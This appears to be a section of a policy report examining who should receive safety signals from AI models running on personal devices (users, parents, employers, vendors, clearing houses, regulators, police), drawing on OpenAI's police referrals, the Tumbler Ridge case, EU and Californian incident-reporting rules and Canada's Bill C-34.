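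## Who should receive a safety signal?

The British plan to block nude images on phones, as described, would not report what a phone had blocked to anyone. Most other proposals involve a recipient besides the user, and the effect of a signal depends heavily on who receives it. If a phone detects that its owner keeps asking about poisons, showing a message on the screen would at worst annoy the owner, but sending the same message to the police could lead to an arrest.

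A suitable recipient can act on the signal without learning much about the user, and has little opportunity to abuse it. Mistakes must also be correctable, because most flags about rare misuse would be wrong. Existing reporting routes provide some evidence on these points, though nearly all start from cloud services whose operators can read the conversation.

### The user and people close to the user

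Users can receive the most detailed signal with the least loss of privacy, since they already have the prompt and the answer. They can check a doubtful fact, stop an agent, or dismiss a mistaken warning without asking anyone. A mistaken block is harder to correct, so the device should at least show the user that it blocked something and offer a way to complain. Apple's guardrails leave both to each app developer.

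OpenAI already alerts some parents about teenagers' use of its chatbot, although the chatbot runs in the cloud rather than on the device. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), parents can link their account to a teenager's but cannot read the conversations. If automated systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents, sharing only the information they need to keep the child safe. In August it planned to add alerts about eating disorders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

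A parent can do things a company can't, such as taking the child to a doctor, and needs to know only that something is wrong. But the parent may be causing the distress, or may punish a teenager for asking about sex. A teenager who wants to show that an alert was mistaken may have to reveal the conversation. OpenAI's reviewers look at a chat before anyone contacts a parent, but if an on-device system doesn't let reviewers see the chat, the parent will receive every false alarm the detector produces.

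OpenAI also planned to let adults choose a trusted contact whom the company would notify when the user might need support. A similar feature could work well with on-device models, because the phone could message the contact without involving the vendor, and the user would have agreed to that recipient in advance. It might help people who dismiss every warning during a crisis, although it would do nothing about someone who wants to hurt others.

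An employer can reasonably receive flags from a laptop it owns, because its security team can investigate them. Business customers do this under Private Safety Processing, where OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity. But a manager could also use the monitor to learn that an employee was asking about joining a union. Employees would need to know what the monitor flags and be able to appeal to someone other than the manager who acted on the flag.

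### The app maker, the device maker and the model developer

Suppose a recipe app keeps suggesting nuts to people who have told it they are allergic. The app maker could correct a prompt that leaves out the allergy, the device maker could improve the filter that checks answers, and the model developer could retrain the model. Each could work from a total across all users, broken down by app, operating system or model version, without knowing which users received the bad recipes.

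On many phones, the device maker also develops the model. With an open-weight model, the developer and device maker are usually separate, and the developer may not know which apps use the model. An app maker that discovered a fault would have to pass the aggregate figures on to the developer, which it might prefer not to do if they were embarrassing.

App makers could misuse individual signals for advertising. A device maker could do more damage because it could combine signals from every app on the phone and may compete with some of the apps whose failures it learns about. These are good reasons to give companies totals that already hide individuals, instead of relying on promises about how they will use more detailed data.

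Companies can also close the accounts of individuals who misuse their services. OpenAI reviews these decisions when people appeal, but the harm from a mistake varies a lot. Someone wrongly banned from a chatbot can use another, whereas Apple's 2021 plan would have disabled the account where people kept their photos.

Closing accounts has little effect on determined offenders, and a person running a downloaded model has no account to close. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a comparison of regulatory models written for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that banned users can move to another company's model or divide their work among several. One company's signal may therefore be useful only if somebody can combine it with signals from other companies.

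### A clearing house

American law already designates a recipient for reports of child sexual abuse material. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, online services must report apparent abuse material they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but they do not have to search for it. Courts have relied on this distinction when defendants argued that companies were searching on the government's behalf. De Mello Barreto quotes one appeals court as explaining that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

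OpenAI sent the Center 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. A clearing house that receives reports from many companies can notice when several concern the same offender, compare pictures with those of known victims, and send the case to the right police force. It needs little more than the image's fingerprint and the account when the image is a copy of a known one, but a person has to look at a new image.

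A clearing house also builds up a national file of accusations, some against people who meant no harm. A wrongly reported person can appeal to the company if it closes their account, but may never learn that a report exists. An appeal would be worthwhile only if the company withdrew the report and the clearing house told any police force that had received it.

The vendor's duty to report does not cover an abuse image that a model makes on a phone and that never leaves the phone, because the vendor doesn't know about it. But if the vendor learned of an apparent abuse image from a device-level flag, it would probably have to report the image, so it could not promise to use such flags only to restrict the model.

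De Mello Barreto considers whether similar rules could cover help with biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A duty to report only what a company discovers would alert other developers to the danger without forcing anyone to monitor users. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. But companies could avoid a duty to report only what they discover by not looking, or by moving their models onto users' devices, where they would have nothing to report.

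The alternative is to require records. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must keep records of customers and transactions and report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records and because the rules covered specific kinds of transaction.

Conversations with an AI system can reveal far more than bank records do. De Mello Barreto therefore looks to *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court protected phone location records even though a phone company held them. The Court considered how revealing the records were, how much they covered, and whether people could avoid creating them. AI conversations are plainly revealing, but the avoidability argument is weaker because people choose to type a prompt. It will become stronger if everyday work comes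 to depend on these tools.

Any recordkeeping rule might need strict limits. De Mello Barreto suggests automated searches only for listed signs of catastrophic misuse, no bulk transfer of other conversations, deletion after a fixed period, and a ban on using the records against lesser crimes. Independent boards could check whether the rule's scope was expanding, and people could sue if someone improperly accessed their data.

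These safeguards make sense for a cloud provider that already has the conversations, but much less for a personal device. A bank has to record a transfer to carry it out, whereas a phone can answer a prompt without storing it. A recordkeeping law for phones would force people to keep a record of their private questions in case the authorities later wanted it.

### Regulators and incident reports

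A regulator usually needs to know which system failed and how badly, but not who was using it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harmful events after an AI model's release, because even well-designed safety policies will miss some harms. Existing agencies could act on many of the reports without new powers over AI.

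The EU's AI Act takes this approach for "high-risk" systems, which include software for choosing job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to collect and analyse data about the system's performance throughout its life. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources.

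Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider usually has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

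These duties depend on a system's purpose, not on where it runs. They would cover a program that ranks job applicants on a recruiter's laptop, but not an ordinary chatbot or notification summariser on a phone. Apple's false news alert would not have required a report under Article 73. An amendment in force since July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including these duties, to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

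The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out how they can comply. Its examples of monitoring after release include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, and privacy-preserving ways to log and analyse a model's inputs and outputs.

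Much of what the Code suggests for open-weight models takes place outside the device. Developers can look for signs of use in public forums, software repositories and known malware, and learn of incidents from police and media reports. Under the Code, they should choose safeguards that suit how they release the model, but they need not build a reporting channel into every downloaded copy.

Models that fit on phones will usually fall below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need

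6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations

or about a fiftieth of the threshold. A large open-weight model can exceed it and still run on a powerful personal computer. Its developer would then have to report a serious incident, but only after somebody had told the developer about it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. Members of the public can also report incidents. The law could therefore cover a very large model on someone's own computer, but it does not cover the small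 models built into phones or require anyone to monitor the device.

None of these incident rules gives a regulator the figures that on-device telemetry would be best at producing, such as how often summaries invent facts. A regulator could require vendors to publish those figures without asking for any prompts. It might misuse the reports by punishing companies that admit errors, which would encourage others to stop measuring them. But a company would know about the accusation and could dispute it, while a person whose device secretly flags them often could not.

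### The police

The 2026 debate about reporting AI users to the police began with the case of a ChatGPT user whose account OpenAI's automated systems had flagged for possible violent misuse in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account and banned the user without telling the police. About eight months later, the 18-year-old user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Canadian police (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

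OpenAI said it had found no credible and imminent planning. The law firm Edelson says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI also argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

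OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had loosened its referral criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI considers the risk imminent. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the banned account. After discovering that the attacker had opened a second account, it promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

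OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or how the figure compared with earlier quarters. Governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for users' content in the first half of the year. Requests and referrals differ, but OpenAI now seems to bring a substantial number of users to police attention on its own judgement.

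Some referrals have probably protected people. In Florida, a former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to kill his ex-girlfriend, who did not know about his threats. OpenAI told the FBI, and local detectives compared the conversation with text messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026).

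In a less clear case, Brazilian police arrested a farmer after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack officers, and spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Keeping the full conversation on a phone under its owner's control would let a wrongly accused person show the context, but it would also let someone who was guilty delete it.

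Anthropic has also referred users to the police. In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) reports that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after describing violent ideas to the company's chatbot, Claude. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two police referrals by Anthropic within six weeks and criticises it for not publishing its threshold for making them. American law lets companies make such disclosures in an emergency but does not clearly require them, so users of different chatbots may face different rules.

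Canadian experts disagree about what the law should require. Law professor Emily Laidlaw thinks a duty to notify the police is possible but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (The Canadian Press, *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026). She wants any such law drafted narrowly to protect users' privacy (paNOW). Michael Geist (2026) would start by making companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Owen and Hayes want Canada to bring consumer chatbots under its online harms law immediately (*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*).

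In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would require regulated chatbots to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt themselves or others, and to direct the user to human help. According to the government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new regulator would issue guidelines on when services should notify the national police. The bill would not make companies proactively search for all harmful content. Neilson, in *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, expects companies to err on the side of caution anyway, reducing their users' privacy and free expression.

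Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* bill (2026) defines a chatbot service as an AI system that "communicates over the Internet". This seems to exclude a model that runs entirely on someone's laptop, though an app that combines local and cloud models might still qualify.

Police referral would be difficult to extend to on-device models even if the law allowed it. OpenAI's reviewers examine the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time before deciding on a referral. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals in a quarter is fewer than one per million. To be that selective, a small classifier on a phone would have to miss most real threats; if it caught more of them, it would flood the police with false reports. Comparable judgements would require someone outside the phone to read private conversations.

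The Tumbler Ridge case is a better argument for clear referral rules at companies that already see threats than for new monitors on personal devices. OpenAI had both the signal and the content, and its staff still disagreed about what to do. A phone that sent only a category and a severity would have given them less information.

### What the public might accept

Surveys about related technology suggest that public support depends strongly on the crime being targeted. *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use and Tax Evasion in Germany* (Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues, 2023) reports whether a representative sample of Germans would accept scanning on their devices. Most would accept it to combat serious crimes such as child abuse and terrorism, but support fell considerably for lesser offences. Most supporters also worried about abuse of the system,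 and only 20% said they were not concerned.

The survey is evidence that many people would tolerate device-level flags for the most serious crimes. It did not cover AI prompts, so it does not show that they would want a chatbot to report what they ask it.

General attitudes to AI are a weaker guide. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% said they were worried about generative AI, 27% optimistic, 17% pessimistic and 11% excited. Someone who worries about AI might want more monitoring of its users, or might distrust the companies that would do it.

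### Matching signals to recipients

The following match of signals to recipients seems the most defensible for personal devices, given these routes and the error rates of current detectors. It gives each recipient only the information they need to act.

| Signal | Recipient | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| A doubtful answer or a risky agent action | The user | The full warning, with a way to dismiss it |
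| Possible self-harm | The user, then a contact the user has chosen | A notice without the conversation |
| Error rates, refusals and crashes | The app maker, device maker or model developer that can fix the fault | Population totals |
| Serious harm from a malfunction | The regulator and the model developer | An incident report without the user's name unless the user agrees |
| A new attack on users' agents | The user, then a clearing house if the user agrees | The attacker's text without the user's own prompts |
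| Abuse images or threats that somebody shares | The clearing house for images, the police for threats | The content and enough context to judge it |

On a laptop managed by an employer, the employer's security team could also receive device-level flags. On a child's phone, a parent could replace the chosen contact, though teenagers have a good claim to know in advance what will trigger an alert.

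People who want to warn only the user would remove the automatic totals and let users send corrections themselves. This would give users more control, but developers would miss errors that users don't notice, including many of the invented stereotypes that AI Forensics found. Supporters of totals think finding those errors justifies a small, well-protected contribution from each phone. Opponents of all reporting worry mainly that a channel built for these totals could later carry other data.

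Only a contact the user has chosen or, on a child's phone, a parent would automatically receive a notice about an individual. In the table, no such report goes from a personal device to a company, a clearing house or the authorities. The main reason for not reporting threats and criminal prompts is that a detector would flag too many innocent people unless someone read their conversations. That reason is much weaker for an image editor that recognises a copy of a known abuse image, because matching is accurate. A clearing house also already exists, and the report could help a real child.

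Child-protection groups can therefore make their strongest case for an exception there. Better detectors will not settle the disagreement, because opponents would still object to searching everyone's device and would expect governments to extend the list. People who prefer to monitor outside the device would add that such an exception would not catch newly generated images or anyone who uses an image model without the monitor.
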